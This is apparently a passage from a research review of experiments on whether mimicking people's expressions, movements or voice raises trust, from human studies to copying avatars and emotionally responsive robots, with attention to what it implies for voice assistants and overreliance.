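Participants trusted happy faces most in every experiment, and in the two that used electrodes they also copied happy faces most. In the first experiment, which had usable recordings from 62 people, those who smiled back more gave higher trust ratings. However, smiling back accounted for only about 0.11 points of the 1.40-point advantage that happy faces had over the others. Copying sadness was associated with lower trust, but the average participant barely copied sad faces. The measure may also have picked up something other than sadness, since people frown when concentrating.

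These were correlations, and the second experiment tested whether copying causes the change in trust. Olszanowski and colleagues told 46 people that they were helping to train face-recognition software, and had them hold their mouths and eyebrows in positions that either matched or opposed the expression on a screen. Participants rated the trustworthiness of smiling people at 5.10 when holding a matching expression and 4.57 when holding an opposing one. The rating was 4.85 when they could move their faces freely, which did not differ reliably from either. Position made no reliable difference for sad and angry faces, so the experiment did not support the idea that copying sadness lowers trust.

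In the third experiment, participants could send some of their points to the person in the video. The points would triple, and that person could later return as many or as few as they liked. The other players were fictitious. In data from 64 people, smiling back was again linked with greater trust, measured this time by how many points participants sent. The link between copying sadness and points sent was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several emotions (p = .090), although Olszanowski and colleagues still describe copied sadness as going with less sharing. They suggest that participants may have doubted whether the sadness was honest.

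In all three experiments, the participant copied the face on the screen and could trust or distrust that face. The nearest equivalent with a machine is a user who smiles back at a smiling avatar. An avatar could produce that effect by smiling first, without mirroring anyone. The experiments do not show how a sad person responds when someone looks sad in return, so they don't provide evidence that an assistant would lose trust by adopting a user's sad voice.

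Two of Diana's experiments have similar limits. In one, 27 people played a trust game with a helper who yawned, scratched and bit her lip or touched her face. Participants who copied these movements more tended to trust slightly less, but the link was not statistically significant. Diana again measured the trust of the person copying, rather than the person being copied. A scratch may also signal stress, so there is little reason to expect that copying it would build trust. In the other experiment, 122 people played in pairs while sensors recorded their sweating. Pairs whose sweating rose and fell together showed no more trust than other pairs. When players could see each other, pairs whose sweating was more closely matched tended to repay less generously.

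### Weaknesses in the evidence

In nearly every experiment on being copied, the person doing the copying knew which participants they were copying. A helper concentrating on someone's posture might also smile more or look at them more warmly, and either could explain why people liked her. To check for this, Chartrand and Bargh filmed 22 of their sessions and had two judges who did not know the hypothesis rate the helper's behaviour. The ratings did not differ significantly between sessions with and without copying, and the helper smiled and made eye contact slightly less when she was copying. But with 11 sessions in each group, the check could reliably detect only a large difference, about 1.25 standard deviations.

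The tipping study is more exposed to this problem. Its abstract describes one waitress who treated her customers in two ways, whereas ABC News' *Are You a Good Tipper?* refers to 59 waiting staff. If there was only one waitress, the result depends on her having been equally cheerful with both groups, because cheerfulness affects tips. ABC News mentions earlier work in which smiling earned waiters more money.

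Helpers also find it hard not to copy. Diana's helpers unconsciously copied the participants even though they were following a script. If the same happened in the comparison groups of other experiments, the effect of copying would look smaller than it is. Software can avoid both problems because it copies exactly as much as its settings specify, which is one reason to test the same idea in virtual reality.

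Later studies have had mixed results. Diana concludes from the literature that for every study with a positive social outcome, there is another whose result is null, negative or dependent on context. In one well-known finding, people were more likely to help after an experimenter had copied them, for instance by picking up dropped pens. Westfal, Mischkowski and colleagues set out to replicate that study directly in *Mimicry and prosocial behavior*. The journal *Psychological Science* accepted their paper in principle, which journals normally do before the results are known. This matters in a field of small studies, because journals otherwise tend to publish the ones that happened to find an effect.

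### When copying backfires

People can also respond badly to being copied too closely. In 1979 Howard Giles and Philip Smith played English listeners recordings of a Canadian speaker who adapted his pronunciation, speed and content to suit them, to varying degrees. Listeners liked some adaptation, but tended to find him patronising when he matched all three at once. This is one of the few classic results about speech rather than posture, and it suggests that a voice assistant that matched everything about its user might do worse than one that matched only speed.

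In *The Too-Much-Mimicry Effect*, Wessler, Loschelder and colleagues had a helper copy participants strongly, subtly or not at all, and then negotiate with them over something that only one side could gain. Participants liked and trusted the helper less after strong copying than after subtle copying. *When Too Much Does Not Pay Off*, a conference summary of two such studies by Wessler, Loschelder and Friese (2019), reported that intense copying made people feel manipulated.

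The same summary includes a result that comes unusually close to overreliance. In negotiations, an opening offer tends to pull the counteroffer towards it, even when the offer is unreasonable, an effect called anchoring. Moderate copying made people more susceptible to anchoring than no copying or intense copying did. Although an opening offer is not a factual claim, and negotiators know that the other side is trying to win, the result is evidence that copying can affect how far people move towards someone else's number, as well as how much they like that person. It differs from the null result that Maddux and colleagues found for bargaining over a single issue, perhaps because they did not control who made the first offer or how high it was.

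The right amount of copying seems to depend on the setting. PsyBlog's *Can You Copy Other People's Body Language Too Much?* quotes 2012 research by Leander and colleagues in which people "literally feel colder" after an inappropriate amount of copying. Chartrand and Bargh mention an older study in which strangers shared a waiting room without talking, and those with more similar postures felt less rapport. Duration also matters. In *Imitation in Mediation*, a mediator who copied negotiators for only the first five minutes did not make agreement more likely (180 participants), but longer and more frequent copying did in a second experiment (102 participants).

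### What this predicts for machines

The four explanations lead to different predictions about a mirroring voice. If people respond to similarity, they should like a voice that speeds up when they do more than one that stays the same, and they should least like one that slows down. They wouldn't have to believe the machine has feelings, or even notice the copying. If people respond to predictability, mirroring has no special advantage. A voice that always moves the opposite way is just as predictable as one that copies, and a voice that never changes is more predictable than either.

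If copying works as a signal of goodwill, its effect should weaken once users know that a formula or trained behavior produces it. Users who think of the assistant as a partner, or who never consider why its voice changed, might still respond. If people instead dislike the absence of copying, the effect depends largely on what they expect from machines. Someone used to flat synthetic voices may not miss it, while someone used to a lively speech-to-speech model might find a static voice cold. In that case, users would gradually come to take mirroring for granted, and it would not earn extra trust.

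In Hess and Fischer's account, the emotion also matters, so users should welcome a returned smile more than returned anger. It is less clear what their account implies for the frightened woman who asked about the cold remedy. She might take a tense voice as a sign that the assistant shares her concern, or it might just alarm her more.

None of these explanations implies that people will think someone who copies them is more competent, and the experiments found different effects. Chartrand and Bargh found more liking and did not measure competence. Maddux and colleagues found more trust, with no reliable change in liking. In a 1969 experiment by Dabbs, which Chartrand and Bargh describe, a helper posing as an interviewee copied the gestures of one of two interviewers. The copied interviewer liked him no more than the other interviewer did, but thought he was well informed and his ideas were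 sound.

Dabbs's result is the most worrying one for a user with a factual question, because someone who thinks an assistant is well informed has less reason to check its answer with a pharmacist than someone who merely likes it. But the evidence is weak. Dabbs's second experiment gave unclear results about copying, and his interviewers were judging a person they could see and question, who may in fact have been well informed.

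## Experiments with avatars that copy head movements

When human helpers copy a participant's movements, their manner can change in other ways too. Avatars, here meaning computer-drawn figures controlled by software, avoid this problem. Researchers can show people the same kind of figure, with the same manner of speaking and blinking, and change only the source of its head movements. In the copying condition, the avatar repeats the participant's head movements after a few seconds. In the comparison condition, it replays movements recorded from someone else, so it moves about as much and as naturally, but its movements don't depend on the participant's.

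Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, argue that experiments with copying avatars are a much stronger test than experiments with a human helper, who can't control the exact timing of their movements. However, the comparison avatar doesn't respond to the participant at all, so people who prefer the copying avatar may like being responded to, whether or not the response is a copy. An avatar that tilted its head sideways whenever the participant nodded would help to separate the effect of copying from the effect of responding.

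### A speech about campus security

This line of work began with an experiment reported in *Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005). According to *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (Jarrett, 2005), 69 students put on a virtual-reality helmet and saw the head and shoulders of a figure that spoke for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy. For half of them, the figure copied their head movements with a four-second delay. For the rest, it repeated the previous participant's head movements. The students knew that the figure was not human (press release, *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear*, 2005).

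Students whose movements the avatar copied found it more persuasive and more likable. According to Hale and Hamilton, the rating scale covered how congenial, knowledgeable and sincere the avatar seemed, so copying may also have made it seem more competent. Being persuaded by an avatar is also closer to relying on it than liking it is. But a campus security policy is a matter of opinion, so students who came to agree with it had not accepted a wrong answer.

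The figure that copied students' head movements may have been more persuasive because it held their attention, so they heard more of the argument. Bailenson's later account of the study, in *Transformed Social Interaction in Collaborative Virtual Environments*, reports that students looked at the figure more when it copied them, and that some in the other group turned far enough away to lose sight of it. If attention mainly explains the result, copying would be less worrying than it looks, because someone who listens closely is also better placed to notice that an argument is bad.

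In a second experiment, on handshakes, the effect of copying on liking depended on the copied person's gender. Bailenson and Yee (2007), in *Virtual Interpersonal Touch and Digital Chameleons*, had 90 students shake hands in pairs through a motorised joystick before negotiating a flat rental. One student in each pair unknowingly received a recording of their own handshake instead of their partner's. Among these students, men liked their partners more than women did.

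### Trusting an avatar with money or with the route

Verberne, Ham and colleagues (2013), in *Trusting digital chameleons*, measured trust directly. Participants met two avatars, which either copied their head movements or did not, and played two games. One was an investment game, in which a player hands over credits and hopes the partner will return a fair share, and the other involved a route planner. Participants liked and trusted the copying avatar more in the route-planning game, but copying made no difference to liking or trust in the investment game.

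Copying raised trust only in the game where the partner needed ability to choose a good route, not in the one where it needed honesty or kindness to return money. One would expect the reverse if copying works as a signal of goodwill. Like Dabbs's result with human interviewers, this pattern would be troubling for anyone who asks an assistant factual questions. However, Hale and Hamilton describe the same results as a difference between the two avatars, with copying helping one and not the other, so it is hard to tell whether the game or the avatar was responsible.

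The same split appeared in a larger driving-simulator experiment, which Verberne, Ham and Midden report in *Trusting a Virtual Driver That Looks, Acts, and Thinks Like You*. The 111 participants met a virtual driver called Bob. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Similarity to Human Drivers Inspires Trust in Self-Driving Cars*, half of them met a version of Bob whose face blended a standard male face with their own, who moved his head as they did, and who shared their driving goals, such as comfort or speed. Participants did not invest significantly more credits in this version, but they trusted him more to drive, both before and after experiencing his driving.

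The experiment can't show how much copied head movements contributed, because no participant met a version of Bob that had only those. Either the face or the shared goals alone could account for the whole effect. Part of the extra trust may also have been justified, since a passenger who wants a smooth ride has good reason to trust a driver who wants the same.

In *Using Interactive Virtual Characters in Social Neuroscience*, Hale, Pan and Hamilton of University College London report two experiments in which copying alone had no detectable effect on trust. In the first, 36 women listened to persuasive speeches from two female avatars, one of which copied the listener's head and torso movements after a four-second delay. They rated both avatars for rapport and trust and played ten rounds of an investment game with each. Copying changed neither the ratings nor the investments. In the second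 experiment, participants and avatars took turns describing photographs. People trusted one of the two avatars more because of how it looked, but copying again had no effect on trust. The analyses covered only 27 and 17 people, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. In both experiments, the trust participants reported was unrelated to how much they invested.

### A preregistered test

Hale and Hamilton then ran two larger studies. In the first, each participant sat at a desk facing a projector screen, which showed a life-sized avatar as if it were sitting across the table. Sensors on the forehead and upper back tracked the participant's movements. The participant and the avatar took turns describing photographs for 30 seconds at a time, and then the participant repeated the task with a second avatar. One of the avatars mirrored the participant's head and torso movements, with a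 delay of one second for half of the 50 people in the analysis and three seconds for the other half.

Rapport was higher with the copying avatar (p = 0.02), but trust, similarity and the smoothness of the conversation did not differ reliably. The rapport result would not have been significant after a correction for the number of things measured. Hale and Hamilton also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The rapport scores were only about three times as likely if copying has an effect as if it has none, which statisticians regard as weak evidence.

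Hale and Hamilton preregistered their second study, publishing the design, exclusion rules and planned analyses in advance, because an exploratory study leaves researchers many choices about how to analyse the data. The 40 people in the analysis were European or East Asian, and each met two European-looking and two East Asian-looking avatars. One avatar of each pair copied the participant's head movements with a three-second delay. Hale and Hamilton calculated that the study had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on rapport in the first study.

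This time they also measured behaviour. Participants walked through a virtual maze in which they could approach an avatar for directions and then follow or ignore its advice. The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 100. For the second study, it averages the results for avatars from the participant's own region and from the other region.

| Measure | Copying avatar | Other avatar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
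| Study 1: rapport | 69 | 63 | 0.02 |
| Study 1: trust rating | 65 | 62 | 0.17 |
| Study 2: liking | 69 | 65.5 | 0.13 |
| Study 2: rapport | 71 | 69.5 | 0.31 |
| Study 2: trust rating | 69 | 65.5 | 0.06 |
| Study 2: approached in the maze (% of trials) | 83 | 82 | 0.67 |
| Study 2: followed advice in the maze (% of trials) | 63 | 62.5 | 0.85 |

In the second study, the effect of copying on rapport shrank from six points to one and a half and was no longer significant. The data were 3.7 times as likely if copying has no effect on rapport as if it has one. Hale and Hamilton consider this study more definitive and conclude that the rapport result in the first may have been a false positive. Whether the avatar seemed to come from the participant's own region made no difference either.

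Trust ratings were 3 points higher for copying avatars in the first study and 3.5 points higher in the second, which could reflect a small real effect. An effect of that size, between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation, is hard to detect with 40 people. Any such effect did not carry over to the maze, where participants followed advice equally often whether or not the avatar had copied them. The maze result is the most relevant to overreliance, although the analysis counted how often people followed advice without separating good advice from bad.

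### People who notice the copying

At the end of each study, Hale and Hamilton asked participants what they had noticed. In the first study, 11 of 36 people had spotted the copying when the avatar copied them after one second, but only 1 of 26 had when the delay was three seconds. In the second study, 8 of 48 spotted it at three seconds, perhaps because they met two copying avatars instead of one.

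| Experiment | Delay | Share who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Bailenson and Yee, campus security speech | 4 seconds | 8 of roughly 35 |
| Hale and colleagues, speeches | 4 seconds | 26% |
| Hale and colleagues, photographs | 4 seconds | 38% |
| Hale and Hamilton, Study 1 | 1 second | 31% |
| Hale and Hamilton, Study 1 | 3 seconds | 4% |
| Hale and Hamilton, Study 2 | 3 seconds | 17% |

About a quarter of the people whose head movements were copied in the 2005 experiment noticed, although accounts usually say that almost nobody did. Eight of the 69 participants noticed, but only about half of the 69 were copied. The table also suggests that a longer delay doesn't guarantee that copying will go unnoticed, since noticing was common at four seconds. *Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008) found that people were more likely to notice a mirror image of their head movements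 than movements in the same direction as their own or about a different axis.

Researchers exclude participants who notice the copying because they may give the ratings they think the experimenter wants. There were also too few of them to study separately. The exclusions do little to bias the comparison in Hale and Hamilton's studies, because every participant met both kinds of avatar and anyone excluded is removed from both conditions. Bailenson and Yee compared two separate groups, and only members of the copied group could be excluded for noticing. If people who notice copying are harder to persuade than average, removing them would have made the copied group seem easier to persuade even if copying had no effect. The bias would probably be small, but it would favour the published result.

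The exclusions also make the results harder to apply to a product on sale, because the experiments describe people who remained unaware of the copying during a few minutes of conversation. Someone who uses an assistant every day has far more opportunity to notice it. *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent to increase synchronization* (Raffard, Salesse and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research suggesting that people who realise they are being copied may like the copier less.

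Copying can also lead people to mistake a computer for a person. In another experiment in *Detecting digital chameleons*, pairs of participants took a very simple version of the Turing test, trying to tell another person from a computer by movement alone. When the computer copied them, they did worse than chance. People might trust a system more if they think it is human, even if copying adds no rapport, although the participants in the 2005 study were persuaded by a figure they knew was artificial.

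### Nodding, eyebrows and posture

Later studies used more complex movements, often combined with other changes. In *Nonverbal Communication in Virtual Reality* (Aburumman, Gillies and colleagues, 2022), 21 people discussed facts about American states with two virtual women. One copied the participant's nods after 0.6 seconds, a delay taken from recordings of real conversations, and gave small rapid nods while the participant spoke. The other kept her head almost still. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the nodding woman 4.92 and the other 4.38. In a maze with eight decision points, they went to the nodding woman for advice 4.62 times on average and to the other 3.38 times.

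The design doesn't isolate the effect of copying, although Aburumman and colleagues read the result as support for the view that copying builds trust. The rapid nods were the kind a listener uses to encourage a speaker, and they didn't copy the participant's movements. Participants also said that the nodding woman paid more attention to what they were saying, as one would expect with any listener who nods. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-value for the maze, 0.045, fits a test that looks for a difference in one direction only, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.09. Participants always followed the advice of whichever woman they had approached, so nodding may have influenced whom they asked, but it didn't affect whether they followed the advice.

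Raffard and colleagues tested 19 people with schizophrenia and 19 without. Both groups felt more comfortable with a virtual figure when it copied their head and torso movements after a varying delay of 0.5 to 4 seconds (1.55 against 1.08 on a scale from −3 to 3). Participants also moved their arms more and copied the figure's forearm movements more often. But they did not like the figure more or find it more attractive, and the difference in the combined rapport score was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The questionnaire had no questions about trust.

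*Mimicry and expressiveness of an ECA in human-agent interaction* (Stevens, Pinchbeck and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which forty women corrected the mistakes of a talking head on a screen. In one part of the session, a hidden operator made the head copy their nods and raised eyebrows. The women made fewer of these gestures when the head copied them, 4.35 on average compared with 5.85. Those who gestured more in the copying part tended to find the head more lifelike, but the link was weak, and it could equally mean that people gesture more at a face they already find lifelike.

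### Whether copied emotion would do more

A defender of mirroring could argue that head movement alone is too weak a signal to convey much social meaning. Hale and Hamilton suggest that more facial expression and nodding might have produced stronger effects, since copied posture between people usually comes with shared expressions, eye contact and well-timed turns in conversation. Their system also copied downward tilts of the head only up to 10 degrees and upward tilts not at all, because those looked unnatural in early trials. Olszanowski and colleagues found that people trust smiling faces far more than angry ones, so copying smiles could plausibly increase trust even though copying head tilts did not.

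The objection that head movement is too thin a signal has some force, but nearly a third of people noticed the copying at a one-second delay. Participants also reported a sense of the avatar's presence similar to that in other virtual-reality research, so they were not ignoring it. A thin signal does not explain why the 2005 experiment, which used head movement alone, found an effect. The weak results do not seem to be limited to avatars. In *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness*, 180 women met a human helper who either copied them or did the opposite, and the women's empathy-related traits explained more than copying did about how close and generous they felt.

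Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Listening and Mirroring*, tested something closer to affect mirroring. They built a virtual reality counsellor that spoke with participants using GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI language model. Cameras in the headset tracked the participant's face. If a smile or a lowered brow lasted 30 video frames, the counsellor copied it, and it also copied head tilts and slouching, typically after two to four seconds. In separate sessions, the counsellor either acknowledged the participant's feelings in words or kept to neutral, professional language. All 20 participants experienced every combination of wording and copying.

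The counsellor's words mattered more than its copied expressions. Participants found it more empathic when it acknowledged their feelings, whereas copying had only a borderline link with how human it seemed. Gomez and colleagues did not include trust among their main measures, and 20 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of copied expressions. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that copying has a strong effect once a face is added.

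In an exploratory analysis, participants who were copied more did rate the counsellor as more empathic, positive and human, especially if they were women. But the counsellor could copy a smile only when the participant smiled. People who were enjoying the conversation probably smiled more, were copied more, and would have given higher ratings anyway.

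## Experiments with robots that respond to a person's emotions

A robot is in the same room as its user, so mirroring the user's mood might have more effect when a robot does it than when an on-screen avatar does. But robots are clumsier than avatars, with noisy motors and faces that can form only a few expressions. Few researchers have tested mirroring by itself. Most have compared a robot that responds in several ways at once with a less responsive one.

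### Early copying robots

Riek, Paul and Robinson (2009), in *When my robot smiles at me*, modified a toy chimpanzee, which they named Virgil, so that software could move its head in response to a camera. Twelve people each told Virgil how they had travelled to the laboratory and then described their first memories of Cambridge. Virgil copied every head movement of four participants without a noticeable delay. It copied only nods with another four, and only blinked with the rest. Participants then rated their satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 120, and their scores ran from 15 to 80, with no significant difference between the groups. With four people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of more than two standard deviations.

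The interviews afterwards are more informative. Three of the four people whose every movement Virgil copied said that it responded appropriately to what they were saying, by moving its head and nodding in agreement. The software tracked only their heads and had no access to their words, so the nods could not have been responses to what they said. The sample is small, but it supports the worry that people mistake a copied nod for agreement. Another participant said that a blank look hardly matters when you are telling a happy story but feels wrong when you are telling a sad one. If so, experiments with cheerful small talk may miss the conversations in which mirroring matters most.

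In an earlier pilot, a hidden operator made Virgil nod and open its mouth in surprise while people told it stories. People preferred this to a version that moved at random. The pilot was more a test of suitable reactions than of copying, since the operator could make Virgil nod at someone who was sitting still. Riek and colleagues found the result unsurprising because the two versions were so different.

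Gonsior, Sosnowski and colleagues (2011), in *Improving aspects of empathy and subjective performance for HRI*, used EDDIE, a robot head with human-like eyes and lips, a lizard's ears and a cockatoo's crown. EDDIE asked questions to guess which person a player was thinking of. It kept a neutral face, copied the player's expressions, or followed a model of social smiling that reflected the player's expressions only indirectly. *Increasing Helpfulness towards a Robot by Emotional Adaption to the User*, a later paper by the same team (Kühnlenz, Sosnowski and colleagues), reports that the 55 players' empathy with the robot averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale for the neutral face, 3.7 for direct copying and 4.4 for the smiling model.

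The team reports a significant increase only for the smiling model. The published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.14 for direct copying against a neutral face. Direct copying also did worse than the smiling model (p of about 0.03), so simple resemblance does not explain the smiling model's effect on players. To measure empathy, players were asked, for instance, whether they would step in if somebody tried to damage EDDIE, but a person could feel protective of a robot without believing what it said.

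### Helping a robot and teaching one

Kühnlenz and colleagues then measured behaviour. Their 84 participants played the same guessing game, and the team varied two things. Before the game, EDDIE asked some players how they were and replied "Me too". During the game, for some players, the team shifted the robot's facial expressions and prosody towards the mood they had reported on a questionnaire. Afterwards, EDDIE announced that the experiment was over and asked for help labelling pictures, a deliberately dull job that players could abandon at any time. The table gives the average number of pictures labelled, out of a possible 80.

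| | Robot said "Me too" | Robot did not |
|---|---|---|
| Face and voice shifted towards the player's mood | 53.3 | 34.6 |
| Face and voice not shifted | 48.6 | 32.4 |

The words "Me too" had a significant effect (p = 0.015), but shifting the face and voice did not. Comparing the two groups that heard "Me too" gives an unusually clean test of affect mirroring, because both met an expressive robot but only one group's robot shifted its expressions towards the player's mood. The group with the mirroring robot labelled about five more pictures than the other, a difference well within what chance would produce.

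The test was mild, though, because 36 of the 43 players who heard "Me too" had said they were in a good mood, so the robot usually mirrored them by looking and sounding slightly happier. Hardly any players experienced a robot sharing a bad mood. Labelling pictures for the robot is also a favour, like leaving a waitress a large tip, so it shows goodwill rather than whether the person would rely on the robot's advice.

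In *Automated Pitch Convergence Improves Learning in a Social, Teachable Robot*, Lubold, Walker and colleagues had middle-school pupils teach mathematics to Nico, a robot that shifted its pitch towards the pupil's. Lubold (2019) later reported that the combination of pitch adaptation and social speech helped pupils learn more.

Learning is a useful outcome to measure because it doesn't depend on what pupils say about the robot, but it doesn't measure how much they rely on it. With a teachable robot, the pupil explains things to the robot, and a pupil who enjoys the conversation may explain more and learn more as a result. The finding suggests that a mirroring voice can benefit users whose task doesn't involve believing the machine.

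### A robot that matched students' emotions

The closest test of whether mirroring a person's emotions makes a robot more persuasive is a University of Turin study, *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025). Forty-two university students talked for 15 to 20 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot that posed as a fellow student. NAO asked about exams, coffee and sleep, and cited research in favour of moderate caffeine and seven to nine hours of sleep a night.

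With 15 students, NAO used a neutral script and its eye lights stayed off. With the other 27, it adapted its lines to what the student had just said. Software transcribed each answer, translated it into English and looked for words associated with eight emotions, such as joy, fear and sadness. NAO then spoke one of eight prepared versions of its next line, and its eyes changed colour to match, with yellow for joy and blue for sadness. The system analysed only the transcript, so it would have missed emotion that a student expressed only through tone of voice.

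The students rated their agreement with six statements about sleep and caffeine before and after the conversation. Matching did not significantly affect how much their views changed. Buracchio and colleagues highlight one statement, that moderate caffeine helps performance. Agreement with it rose from 2.9 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale in the matched group. They call the rise significant, but the p-value they report for it is 0.158. Overall, students in the matched group did not reveal more about themselves or speak more emotionally, although they did at a few points in the conversation.

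About 30% of students in the matched group said they were willing to change how they studied, and nobody in the neutral group said this. But when the experimenters later offered everyone a drink, about 54% of the matched group chose one with caffeine, compared with 27% of the neutral group. That difference was not significant, and a single coffee is consistent with the robot's advice, so the drink choices are weak evidence about persuasion and don't show that the matched group followed the advice more.

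Students' ideas about the robot's mind did change. The matched group gave NAO higher scores for knowing and understanding things (25.5 against 21.5), for having emotions (20.0 against 15.1) and for having wishes and intentions (21.9 against 19.3). They also found it more empathic. However, the paper describes each of these scales as running from 0 to 10, which cannot be right because all the averages are above 10, and several p-values do not match the test results reported with them. When the p-values are recalculated, the differences in knowledge and emotion remain significant (p of about 0.04 and 0.03), but the difference in intentions does not (about 0.25). The difference in emotional responsiveness, part of the empathy questionnaire, has the strongest statistical support (about 0.002).

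The exclusions also favour the matched robot, because they removed conversations in which it performed badly. The team left out five conversations because of technical faults and three because NAO had misread the student's emotions too often. One excluded person had complained that the robot did not fully understand their answers. A neutral robot can't misread anyone's emotions, so the team excluded nobody from the neutral group.

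### Seeing more of a mind without following more advice

The calibration gap and discrimination both depend on how often people accept what a system tells them. If matching changes only what people think is happening inside the robot, neither measure changes. In that case, the Turin students would have misunderstood what NAO was but been no worse at deciding what to believe about coffee.

That result is weak evidence. With groups of 19 and 15 students in the final analysis, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation, so it could have missed a moderate effect on persuasion. The students also knew a lot about their own sleep and coffee habits, and needed a robot's opinion less than the woman asking about her father's tablets did. And NAO's advice was sound, so a more persuasive robot would have improved the students' beliefs. Their unchanged beliefs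 therefore don't show that they would resist bad advice.

The higher score for knowing and understanding deserves the most attention. Warm feelings towards a robot relate to how benevolent it seems, but a belief that it understands things is closer to what Mayer and colleagues called ability. Someone with that belief might rely on the robot more when a question falls outside their own experience. The Turin researchers did not test this. In the experiment with EDDIE, the robot also seemed more human and more alive when it said "Me too". Players' behaviour changed as well, but they were doing the robot a favour rather than taking its word for something.

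### A charming robot that made mistakes

A person who sees a mind in a robot may also judge its mistakes differently. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues studied 50 men who each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot. A hidden person operated Pepper from a script. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening to half of the men, but with the other half it said the same things and stayed motionless.

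Each man had three sessions with the robot, Pepper, and each session began with four minutes of small talk. He then imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for one he had not chosen. Next he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could revise his ranking. Pepper made sense in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, went off topic, asked him to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its choices. The researchers filmed the sessions and counted how often he changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion.

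Once Pepper began making mistakes, its influence on the men's choices fell by more than half. Reported trust fell with both versions, but the two universities disagree about how much the versions differed. Drexel University describes a similarly sharp drop for both, whereas George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust declined faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot. The title of the researchers' popular article, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), fits George Mason's account. According to Drexel, men who trusted the expressive robot less also followed it less, while trust in the motionless robot was only loosely connected to whether men followed it.

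The team also measured brain activity and took saliva samples to track oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding. Oxytocin rose when the robot made mistakes, and higher levels were linked to lower trust in the expressive robot. The researchers suggest that the men saw its errors as bad manners from a social partner rather than a technical fault. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it is better treated as an idea to test in another experiment.

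Contrary to the simple account of overtrust, the robot's charm did not keep people trusting it after it stopped deserving their trust. If anything, people's behaviour followed their falling trust more closely when the robot was expressive, as good calibration requires. Ewart de Visser, one of the researchers, draws a similar lesson in George Mason's account, that trust "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized".

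But Pepper's mistakes were easy to notice, because anyone can tell when a robot interrupts or talks nonsense. A wrong answer about blood-pressure tablets can sound just like a right one. An expressive manner might well make people judge the errors they notice more harshly, but they could still be misled by the ones they miss. The experiment also can't show how often the men accepted something false, because its topics, desert-island items and paintings, are largely matters of opinion.

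Part of the fall in influence may not have been due to trust either. An illogical argument is less convincing whoever makes it, and because the mistakes always came in the third session, some men may have been tired of changing their minds. This is less of a problem for the comparison between the two robots, since both groups went through the same sequence. Even so, a link that appears in one group of about 25 men and not in another is weak evidence that the groups differ.

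### A sad face after a failure

If a robot's mistakes reduce people's trust in it, an emotional display might restore some of that trust. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), using 30 students and a four-legged robot with an arm and a small screen. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the remaining bricks in the other. After a success it showed a glad face and spoke a brief confirmation. After a planned failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

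| Trust score (0 to 100) | After success | After failure | After sad face and apology | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

The apology contained no evidence that the robot would do better next time, so a rise of eight or nine points might look like unwarranted trust. But it's hard to be sure the apology caused the rise, because every student saw the sad face and heard the apology. Without a comparison group that got neither, the recovery could partly reflect annoyance wearing off.

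The trust questionnaire covers how friendly and pleasant the robot is, as well as how reliable. Ratings of warmth and communication recovered strongly, rising above their starting level in the fetching task, while ratings of competence recovered only partly. Some of the recovered "trust" was therefore liking. When Naderi and colleagues asked whether the students would give the robot another chance, 90% said yes after one failure but only 63% after two, even though the robot had apologised again.

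Among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the first apology. Several pessimists said that on a noisy building site they would rather have the mistake fixed than hear an apology. Some of the most optimistic students found it odd that a robot with a dog-like face apologised in a human voice.

### Expressive robots and mirroring robots

The robot made the sad face after its own failure, and would have made the same face for a cheerful student as for a gloomy one. Pepper's "uh-huh" depended on when a man was speaking, but not on how he felt or moved. In George Mason's account, Pepper's cues "mimicked human conversation". They did resemble the way people generally talk, but they did not copy the man who was speaking.

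A robot's facial expression can raise reported trust even when it doesn't mirror the user's mood. In *The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior* (Yueh, Lin and Lin), 53 older adults in Taiwan played a game with two robots, one with a happy face and one with an unhappy face. They reported more trust in the happy robot, and the difference was larger when the robot mostly left them out of the game. A robot that mirrored a sad user would have to give up the happy face that these participants trusted more.

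| Robot | What its expression followed | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Virgil | The user's head movements | A robot that copied only nods, or one that blinked |
| EDDIE, first study | The user's face, directly or indirectly | A neutral face |
| EDDIE, second study | The mood the user had reported | An equally expressive robot without the shift |
| NAO | Emotion words in the user's last answer | Neutral wording, with the eye lights off |
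| Pepper | A script and a hidden operator | A motionless robot |
| Four-legged robot | Its own success or failure | Nothing |
| Robots in the game | A fixed happy or unhappy face | The opposite face |

Only the second study with EDDIE compared a robot that matched the user's mood with an equally expressive one that didn't, and it found no effect of the matching. In the Turin experiment, the neutral NAO neither matched the students' emotions nor expressed any of its own. Students might have seen just as much of a mind in a NAO that expressed emotions at random, or they might have found it erratic. Adding a third group that heard lines chosen for someone else's emotions would have shown which.

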